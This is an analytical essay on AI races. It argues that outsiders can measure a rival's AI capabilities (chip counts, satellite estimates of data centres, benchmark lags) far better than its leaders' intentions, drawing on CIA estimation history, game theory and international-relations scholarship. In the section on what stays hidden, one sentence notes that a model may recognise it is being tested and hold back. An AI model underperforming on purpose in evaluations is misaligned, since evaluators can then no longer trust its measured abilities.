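# Why rival capabilities are easier to measure than rival intentions, and what follows for AI races

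## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A rival's capabilities are what it can do, and its intentions are what it plans to do. Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence analysts have long found capabilities easier to estimate, because factories, weapons and computers leave physical traces and plans mostly do not. The difference matters in an AI race, where governments or companies hurry to build more powerful AI than their competitors and may neglect safety. Leaders in such a race can now ask AI systems about their competitors, and there is an argument that good answers would make the race more dangerous.

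Suppose an American president asks an AI advisor about China's AI programme. The advisor can give numbers for computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. That gives it roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million "H100-equivalents" by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity. The unit expresses any chip's peak speed as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. In ChinaTalk's companion analysis, a colleague counted workloads instead of chips and reached 2.8 million before the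 two analysts compared results.

The president then asks what China's leaders want. The reply is a paragraph that would fit almost any large power: they value self-reliance, distrust American motives, and might or might not slow down if the United States did.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range whose width is nearly half of ChinaTalk's national total. ChinaTalk's second analyst also concedes that both counts could contain errors that happen to cancel out. Still, the president has learned roughly how much computing power China has, while nothing comparable narrows down what its leaders want.

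### The argument in steps

1. *Outsiders can measure a rival's AI capabilities fairly well.* Agreement between independent methods would support this. A rival that hid a large share of its chips, or a model far ahead of anything it had released, would break it.
2. *Outsiders mostly cannot establish a rival's intentions.* A long record of analysts misjudging what foreign leaders planned would support this. A dependable way to read plans, or actions that prove them, would break it.
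3. *Accurate information about capabilities makes racers less careful.* Support would come from models and experiments in which players cut safety once they see each other's strength. Cases in which the truth calmed a side that had overestimated its rival would count against it.
4. *Accurate information about intentions would reassure racers.* This needs rivals who really would hold back if others did. It fails where the rival means to race regardless, or where racing pays whatever the rival does.
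5. *So better-informed advisors mainly make races worse.* They supply plenty of the alarming kind of truth and little of the calming kind.

The conclusion does not quite follow, even if every premise is true, because it depends on how much an advisor adds to what a leader already knows. If outsiders already measure capabilities well, a better advisor may have little to add about them, while leaders know so little about intentions that there is much more room for improvement. The argument must therefore also assume that AI will improve estimates of capability more than estimates of intention. Evidence that AI systems were getting better at predicting what governments do would weaken the argument, even if the systems never became very good at it.

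Scholars of international relations will recognise this pessimism. Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) predicts a spiral of competition between Washington and Beijing because each is unsure of the other's intentions and aware of its formidable capabilities. That prediction does not depend on AI. The advisor adds a reason to expect that awareness of capabilities will grow faster than any remedy for uncertainty about intentions.

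### Capability, intention, motive, expectation

People confuse several things when they ask what a rival is "up to". Here, a capability is what an actor can do now or soon, for instance whether a Chinese company could train a model of a given size by next spring. An intention is what the actor plans to do, including what it would do if its rival held back, such as whether that company would go ahead with the training run if American companies had paused theirs.

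A state's intentions depend on its motives. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Charles Glaser distinguishes states that want security from states moved by "greed", and treats these motives as separate from military capability and from what a state knows about its adversary's motives. One government might plan a very large training run because it fears being at the mercy of whoever builds advanced AI first. Another might plan the same run because it wants to dominate its neighbours. Both have the same intention today, but a credible promise of security could change only the first government's plans.

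Leaders may race even though they would much rather not, because they expect the other side never to pause or because they expect machines smarter than people within three years. An outsider who reports only that these leaders plan to race is correct about their intentions but omits the most useful information, which is the expectation behind the plan.

The advisor in the argument is *intent-aligned*, meaning it tries to do what the person it serves wants, and it advises that person honestly. "Intent" here means the user's intent, not the rival's. The argument is interesting because the trouble comes from true statements, made in good faith to someone who asked for them, rather than from the more familiar danger of an AI system that lies to a president or pursues its own goals.

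Those statements can do harm only if safety precautions put a developer at a disadvantage, because otherwise news about a rival would give it no reason to skimp on them. The *safety-performance trade-off* is the choice between precautions that lower the risk of disaster and speed that raises the chance of winning. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives two versions of it. The mechanisms that keep an AI system under control might take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works, or they might make the system run slower, in his example by a factor of a hundred. A developer with a long lead can accept either setback and stay in front, but in a close race it could lose the lead.

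### Two games

Whether good news about a rival's intentions can help depends on what each side gains by racing while the other holds back. Two standard games from game theory show this. In both, governments A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI programme or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

The *stag hunt* takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In an AI race with this structure, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and prefers to race if the other races.

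| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If A is sure that B will race, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. If A is unsure, let *p* be the chance that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by holding back only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer restraint can still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. A trustworthy report on B's intentions could raise A's estimate of *p* above two thirds.

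In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Raising only the reward for racing against a restrained rival, from 3 to 5, turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A races even if it knows for certain that B will hold back, because racing gives it a payoff of 5. Anyone who claims that knowing a rival's intentions would calm an AI race is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the race resembles a stag hunt.

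### Capabilities first: the intelligence tradition

The idea that analysts should stick to capabilities is much older than AI. Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, one of a set of papers that circulated inside the CIA in 1956, traces the US Army's "capabilities doctrine" to the years after the First World War. Before then, an intelligence officer estimated the enemy's mission and deduced from it what the enemy would do. Reformers thought this relied too much on clairvoyance. Under their doctrine, the intelligence officer lists what the enemy *can* do, and the commander tests each of his own options against every item on the list. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the Army's staff college supported the doctrine with the example of the German general von Kluck, who in the earlier war had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different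 orders, so that even a perfect reading of his intentions would have been out of date within hours.

The young CIA borrowed the doctrine, and Abbot Smith examined how well it fitted in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*. Smith defined a capability, for the CIA's purposes, as a course of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect American security if carried out. He thought predicting what a nation *will* do takes "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck". Stating what it *can* do needs some of these too, but officers can teach that work and refine its methods. His reason is close to the asymmetry in the AI argument. Analysts can usually establish that an action is physically beyond a country, but rarely that it is politically or psychologically beyond it. Few people foresaw that Tito would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would give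 up isolationism. Smith advised treating many possible actions as improbable but none as impossible.

Smith also distinguished "gross" capability, which ignores opposition, from "net" capability, which accounts for it. The president's 2.7 million H100-equivalents are a gross figure. Whether China could win the race depends on its net capability, which changes whenever the United States builds another data centre. Kehm disliked the terms because he thought capabilities meant little apart from stated circumstances, but he agreed that an analyst can predict what an enemy will achieve only by also knowing his own side's resources and plans.

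Neither man managed to keep intentions out. Any major country can do far more things than a report has room for, so analysts must leave some out, and Smith admitted that they drop many because they judge that the country will not do them. Britain could have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, but American analysts left this out of their estimates because it would have served no known British purpose. Colonel Sanford Kirtland had defended estimates of intentions in a 1954 thesis at the Air War College. A review of it in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956) warns that an estimator may believe he is using fairly certain data about capabilities when he is really relying on speculation about intentions. An AI advisor that decides which Chinese data centres deserve a president's attention makes the same kind of judgement, and its precise figures could hide this.

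Commanders can also make assumptions about intentions without acknowledging them. Kehm quotes an officer who taught his subordinates to pick the plan that did best against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm objects that this is a guess about intentions, since it assumes the enemy will do the worst it can. Such a guess can then distort the measurement of capability. Frank Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, found that analysts who took hostility for granted assumed the worst when in doubt and so overestimated what the adversary could build. A leader who is told only about a rival's capabilities will probably guess its intentions, and there is no reason to expect that guess to be charitable.

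Accounts differ on how strict the old rule against estimating intentions was. Stech's later study, *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions*, describes military analysts of the 1950s as flatly prohibited from estimating intentions. Kehm, writing at the time, reports that Army teaching on strategic intelligence had covered both capabilities and intentions since at least the Second World War, and that the restriction applied to combat intelligence. He wanted every estimate to include a paragraph on intentions, with the evidence attached. He thought a government's intentions were easier to read than a single commander's, because past conduct, domestic pressures and economic circumstances shape them and can be observed. He credited the British with reading Germany well in both world wars. Yet he accepted that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and that deception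 was a real danger.

Practitioners still repeat the contrast. *From the Mind to the Feet*, a collection of essays that grew out of a US Defense Department project, cites the retired Air Force general Robert Elder for the view that Americans estimate an adversary's capabilities well and his intent less well. Such experienced opinion deserves some weight. But Smith and Kehm argued from anecdotes, and neither checked whether past estimates of capabilities had proved right more often than past estimates of intent.

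### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's paper, the other source of the idea, starts instead with what AI developers should choose to reveal. Bostrom judges openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly good in the long run. He is warier of openness about source code, science and "possibly capability", because such openness could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives.

If developers all have the same code and science, and so the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. The leader then can't pause or accept a slower but safer system without risking its lead. If enough teams are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

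That mechanism does not apply to knowledge *about* capabilities, because publishing a test score or a count of chips changes only what rivals believe, while publishing an algorithm makes them stronger. For openness about capabilities, Bostrom relies on a simple model, cited in a single footnote, that he had published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In that model, greater transparency about capabilities worsens the race on average even when it reveals nothing technically useful. The argument about advisors depends on this result, but Bostrom says only that "some models" point this way.

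Bostrom also sees a benefit, because societies can prepare if outsiders know what AI can do and how fast developers expect it to improve. More accurate forecasts of the risk of losing control could bring more investment in solutions where they are most needed. Governments could also see when and where to step in to keep control of advanced AI, which would make nationalisation more likely. Bostrom is unsure whether this helps keep AI safe on balance, though he leans towards thinking wider foresight improves the politics. The same chip count that alarms a president could also lead a legislature to fund safety research, a possibility that an argument about the racers alone leaves out.

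Bostrom views openness about goals more positively, because it favours projects whose aims many people can accept and may build trust. The more competitors believe they would still gain from a rival's success, the less reason they have to sacrifice safety for speed. Bostrom suggests ways to give them grounds for that belief, including cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and a neutral third party that monitors progress. He also notes that announcing a policy of openness may not be enough, because a policy that a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of AI.

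Bostrom was writing about disclosure, which a developer can grant or refuse. But an advisor with satellite images and trade records can estimate a rival's computing power without the rival's permission. It can therefore force openness about capabilities, which Bostrom had doubts about. The openness about goals that he welcomed still depends largely on the rival's willingness to disclose them credibly.

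## How well can outsiders measure a rival's AI capabilities?

Outsiders can count the computing power that goes into an AI programme, test the models it produces, and see how many people use and pay for those models. Most public figures concern the United States and China, and many come from one research institute, Epoch AI, so its mistakes spread. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing power by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog*.

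### Counting chips

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales of AI chips, so analysts estimate them from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and then divides each share by the model's average price. For the H100 and the similar H200, that price ranges from $22,000 to $35,000 depending on the year.

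Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors of about 8% and 15% are small for estimates that depend on press reports about prices. This comparison is not a fully independent test, though, because Epoch AI had raised some of its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's disclosure.

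Epoch AI has no such check for Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, so it combines the volumes that other analysts publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Nvidia has good reason to study Huawei closely, yet The Wire China found that an Nvidia report on this competitor contained no new modelling of its own and cited SemiAnalysis, a think tank and several Wall Street firms. Estimates that look separate can therefore come from the same few analysts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. Nvidia's report also cited a Reuters story about a stockpile of two to three million Huawei chips, more than SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates for both years combined. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made those chips, and Huawei had obtained them through a Chinese intermediary.

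Still, the American lead in chip production is so large that these doubts hardly affect the ranking. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. Even the top of that range, which is more than twice the bottom, is only about 2% of the American figure.

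Smuggling adds much more uncertainty to China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it from both ends of the trade. On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounts this figure, since many of the allegations remain unproven and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

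Dealers in China can sell the banned chips legally, so reporters have been able to find and count the dealers. Multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each handles gives about 700,000, with an even wider interval than the previous estimate. Epoch AI combines the two estimates to get 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Customs records also point to a large trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

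Even legally sold chips can be hard to count. ChinaTalk's estimates are least certain for chips such as Nvidia's A100, which was sold worldwide before the American export controls of October 2022, because analysts can only estimate how many went to China. The versions Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market are easier to count. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China misses. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

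Epoch AI calculates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even if China's true share were twice as large, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China. An outsider can therefore be confident about which country has more computing power while being quite unsure how much the other has.

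### From cooling towers to a training run

Satellite images can show where many of the chips went. AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, and Epoch AI considers equipment of this size hard to hide. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres then gives this formula:

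IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

The Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye compared with Colossus 2, is a good example. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because one building had only three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling, far too little for powerful AI chips. Three of the four remaining buildings appeared to be running by August 2026, based on parked cars, what looked like water vapour above a tower, and the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images.

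| Quantity | How it follows | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power the cooling can support | Type, size and number of units on four buildings | 286 megawatts |
| Power in use | Three running buildings, with about 76% of racks occupied | 170 megawatts |
| Chips | Huawei's sales mix four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Peak speed | Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second |
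| A 100-day training run | The whole site at 30% of peak speed | About 4 × 10²⁶ operations |

The power in use and the peak speed come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last row multiplies the peak speed by 8.64 million seconds (100 days) and by 0.3. The 0.3 is an assumption, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and satellite images can't show how much.

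The uncertainty grows at every step. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for the number of H100-equivalents runs from 36,000 to 141,000, nearly a factor of four. Allowing the chips' average speed to vary from 20% to 40% of their peak widens the range for the training run to a factor of eight, from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 9.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even that range assumes Huawei gives the whole site to one model for 100 days. The campus probably serves many customers, so the estimate is best read as a rough ceiling.

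Cottier and Bye also checked that the chip count was plausible. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11% of them, a believable share for one of the country's largest sites. Power alone would have been a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* reports about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt at a site in Nebraska, compared with about 480 at Horinger, because Google's chips do more work for the same electricity.

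In cases where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its cooling model's estimates came to between 77% and 118% of that figure. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same cases. The model was badly wrong at least once, when analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and it gave 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible amount for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans. In the United States, analysts can often catch such errors by checking permits, which can state the power or cooling capacity directly. Estimates for countries that publish fewer documents are probably less accurate. Other researchers also cannot easily repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale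 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, and that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

A rival might be able to hide a large share of its chips. Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and it probably misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. But hidden data centres can't contain more chips than were made and delivered, so counting those chips gives an upper limit on what a rival could hide. That limit is imprecise for China because of smuggling and the reported stockpile.

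The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that computing capacity at the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Horinger has grown about as fast, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 fourteen months later.

### Testing what a rival releases

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it directly. Many leading Chinese models are "open-weight", which means the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

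Analysts usually express the gap as a delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days before each open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the delay had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

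Other indexes show longer delays for China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that lag at about 4.4 months, using the evaluator METR's data on how long a task models can complete.

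The error on a single model's score is nearly as large as the lag being measured. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several leading models are three to five points wide. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score rose by about 14 points per year, so three to five points equal two and a half to four months of progress. The average lag over several years of releases is therefore more reliable than a claim that one new model is "three months behind".

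Percentages make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller, because a few per cent can represent months of work. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* found that the gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, only 8% below the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

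SPAR also found that developers' self-reported scores are about five percentage points higher than verified ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This difference is as large as most estimates of the gap between the two countries, so comparing one side's self-reported scores with the other's verified scores could make a lead appear or disappear.

Assessments of a single model can diverge widely, as they did for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026. On the company's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Four days after the announcement, Shen reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks (2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).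 British and American government testers then examined its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model is told of a software flaw and must build a working attack on it. K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release.

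These results are consistent, because a model can be close to the leaders at most tasks and far behind at one. For a president worried about national security, the hacking test probably matters more than the average. Governments can run such tests on any model they can download.

### Users, revenue and prices

A country's AI models can score well on tests without many people adopting or paying for them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a wider gap than test scores suggest. Chinese AI revenue is hard to estimate because some of it comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising. Estimates for American companies vary too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and criticise others for inflating the figure.

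Revenue also misses much of the use of open-weight models. If an American business runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the Chinese developer may earn nothing from it. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, measures some of this use. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. But a token count includes trivial uses as well as valuable ones, and nobody has a full count for models that companies run privately.

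Outsiders can't tell from a model's public price how much it costs to run. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a leading index at 30% of the price. A low price could reflect an efficient model, or a company that accepts losses to win customers.

Deployment is therefore the least precise of the three kinds of evidence. It can show that American companies earn several times more from AI, but it is much less useful for measuring how heavily a rival's army or industry relies on AI.

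### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that tested outsiders' estimates of China's AI capabilities. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Investors seem to have believed that America's lead in chips guaranteed a longer lead in models.

Much of the evidence had been public for a month. In December 2024 DeepSeek had released V3, the model it built R1 on, along with a technical report. The report put V3's final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at rental prices. Those figures exclude earlier research and experiments. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a site with Horinger's estimated capacity could supply the same number of chip-hours in about a day and a half.

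How far R1 closed the gap depends on the measure. The Stanford report says it briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind at release, which dates back to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That lag is at the short end of the range Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

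So outsiders could measure R1's capabilities accurately within weeks of its release. They had done much worse at predicting those capabilities from DeepSeek's supply of chips, because better algorithms let the company get more out of each chip. This seriously weakens any forecast based on computing power, including the one for Horinger. A training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations could produce a much better model with next year's methods than with this year's.

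Outsiders were still trying to establish the facts about DeepSeek's hardware in August 2026, when a transcript of remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares what Liang said about the company's computing resources and Huawei's systems with public disclosures and supply-chain data. Developers rarely volunteer such information. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, examined its 4,000 most downloaded models as of May 2026, it found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory that had mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its published documents. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, without saying so in its technical reports.

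### What stays hidden

Anyone could download the DeepSeek model that surprised investors, but leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. No public benchmark could have revealed this capability, because outsiders could not run the models. Raschka measured delays only between released models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

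This blind spot affects the two countries differently. Washington can download China's best open-weight models and test them for as long as it likes, but it has to estimate Chinese chip supplies from indictments, gaps in customs data and analysts' guesses. Beijing can learn a good deal about American computing power from company accounts and building permits, but it cannot examine the unreleased American models that matter most. Counting secret models could narrow the measured gap if they were Chinese or widen it if they were American. Outsiders have little evidence about such models unless the rival agrees to inspections or spies succeed.

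Even tests of released models lose their value. Every benchmark belongs to a particular era, as Cloutier and colleagues put it, and newer models eventually outgrow it. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software bugs, was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, in which case its score will understate what it can do.

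Future progress is even harder to estimate. A better algorithm needs no new building, and it can make the chips that outsiders have already counted more useful, much as new warheads could make missiles that Cold War analysts had already counted more powerful. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that progress will become faster and less predictable as AI takes over more of its own development. The essay calls this uncertainty structural and says that no amount of intelligence or investment can eliminate it. That seems too strong for chips and data centres, where satellite images and sales records reduce the uncertainty, but it is reasonable for discoveries that a rival's researchers have not yet made.

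Even a good measurement of a model does not settle its military value. The AI Prospects essay points out that systems which excel in controlled conditions often fail against an opponent who adapts, and that armies have repeatedly misjudged how new weapons would perform, from tanks in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts. A government may also not know what its rival has already broken into. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation had access to critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. In the CIA's old terms, these are questions about net capability, and secrecy can leave analysts unsure even of their own side's strength.

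The argument's first premise therefore holds for physical inputs and released models. Outsiders can establish who has more chips, estimate a large data centre's capacity to within about a factor of two, and place a released model within a few months of its competitors. The premise is weak for secret models, future progress and military advantage. An honest advisor could give a president good figures for China's chips and its latest public model, but would be much less certain whether China is close to winning.

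## Why are a rival leader's intentions harder to establish?

Satellites can photograph the cooling towers of a Chinese data centre, but analysts have to use speeches, budgets, appointments and past conduct to infer what China's leaders plan to do with the computers inside. Better data would remove only some of the difficulties.

### Why plans are hard to read

Only a handful of people may know what a government intends, and a plan leaves little trace until someone acts on it. In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies correctly anticipated that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large-scale attack on Ukraine. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, point out that the agencies did so only after obtaining specific intelligence about Moscow's plans. Putin's long essay that summer on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians raised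 alarm but didn't convince analysts that an invasion was imminent. Outsiders can therefore sometimes discover a plan, though often late. Continuing a training run while a rival pauses would also require nothing as visible as the troops and supplies that an invasion requires near a border.

Leaders also have reasons to mislead. Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before invading Ukraine he told the German chancellor Olaf Scholz that he would pull back his troops. Bick and Potter still think that analysts give too little weight to what leaders say, because many leaders are honest about their long-term aims even when they lie about timing and methods. In the 2010s, Chinese leaders called for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI. Many analysts dismissed this because they assumed China would not accept the costs, but sweeping industrial policies followed.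 However, Bick and Potter chose their examples knowing how events turned out, and a fair test would also count the grand declarations that came to nothing. Lies about timing also matter a great deal in an AI race, since a lead may last only a few months.

Even a correct reading of a leader's intentions can go out of date, because leaders and their circumstances change. In 2013 China's premier, Li Keqiang, courted Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, and praised the jobs it had created. The government later targeted Alibaba in a crackdown on technology companies. By early 2025 Xi Jinping was meeting technology founders again, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. A government can reverse its plans abruptly, whereas a count of chips usually goes out of date in a predictable direction, because companies keep adding more.

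Some intentions depend on what the observer does. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did. Any plan he had therefore depended on Israel's actions. The argument about AI races similarly depends on what a rival would do if its opponent held back. Nobody can observe that while both sides are racing, and the rival's leaders may not have decided.

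Equipment often doesn't reveal a leader's intentions because it can serve several plans. In a July 1972 telegram, the State Department correctly noted that India had advanced nuclear facilities, but it also said that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons. India was already preparing the nuclear test it carried out in 1974. When Algeria built a reactor with Chinese help, American officials could not tell whether it was for research or for bombs. A data centre reveals even less about its purpose. The same chips can run a hospital's software or search for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and their owner can switch between these uses without altering the building.

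Finally, analysts seldom find out whether they were right about a leader's intentions. Epoch AI could check its chip estimates against Nvidia's disclosure, but leaders make no comparable disclosure of their past intentions. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by the end of the 1960s, and Egypt never built any. An analyst who took Nasser at his word was wrong about what Egypt would do, but may have been right about what Nasser intended in 1961. He could have been bluffing, or he could have meant it and later changed his mind or found the task too hard. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Sebastian Rosato notes that scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Forecasters can check predictions about actions, such as whether a country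 will invade by a certain date, but they can't check a prediction of what China would do during an American pause unless America pauses.

### Rosato and his critics

Rosato concludes that great powers can almost never be confident of each other's peaceful intentions. Even in a democracy, a few officials know the plans and can lie about them. Peaceful governments also have reasons to mislead, because looking aggressive may deter an attack. Outsiders must rely on indirect clues, and Rosato considers each of them unreliable. A state's goals don't reveal its plans, since a state that wants only security may still plan to get it by destroying its rivals. States rarely make large arms cuts, which would leave them vulnerable, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Powerful states have often joined international institutions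 and then broken their promises about the use of force. Even a correct judgement of a government's intentions would be little help in predicting those of the next government.

In his 2021 book, Rosato tested this view on five relationships in which great powers seemed to have trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Such cases should be the hardest for a theory of distrust to explain. In a review of the book, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) reports that Rosato found persistent uncertainty in all five, with some crises serious enough to threaten war. Where one side stopped competing, Rosato attributes this to a lack of resources rather than to trust. Irfan doubts that the Soviet case supports the theory, since a state too weak to compete may no longer be a great power.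 Irfan also asks how a state can have intentions at all, when intentions exist in the minds of individuals.

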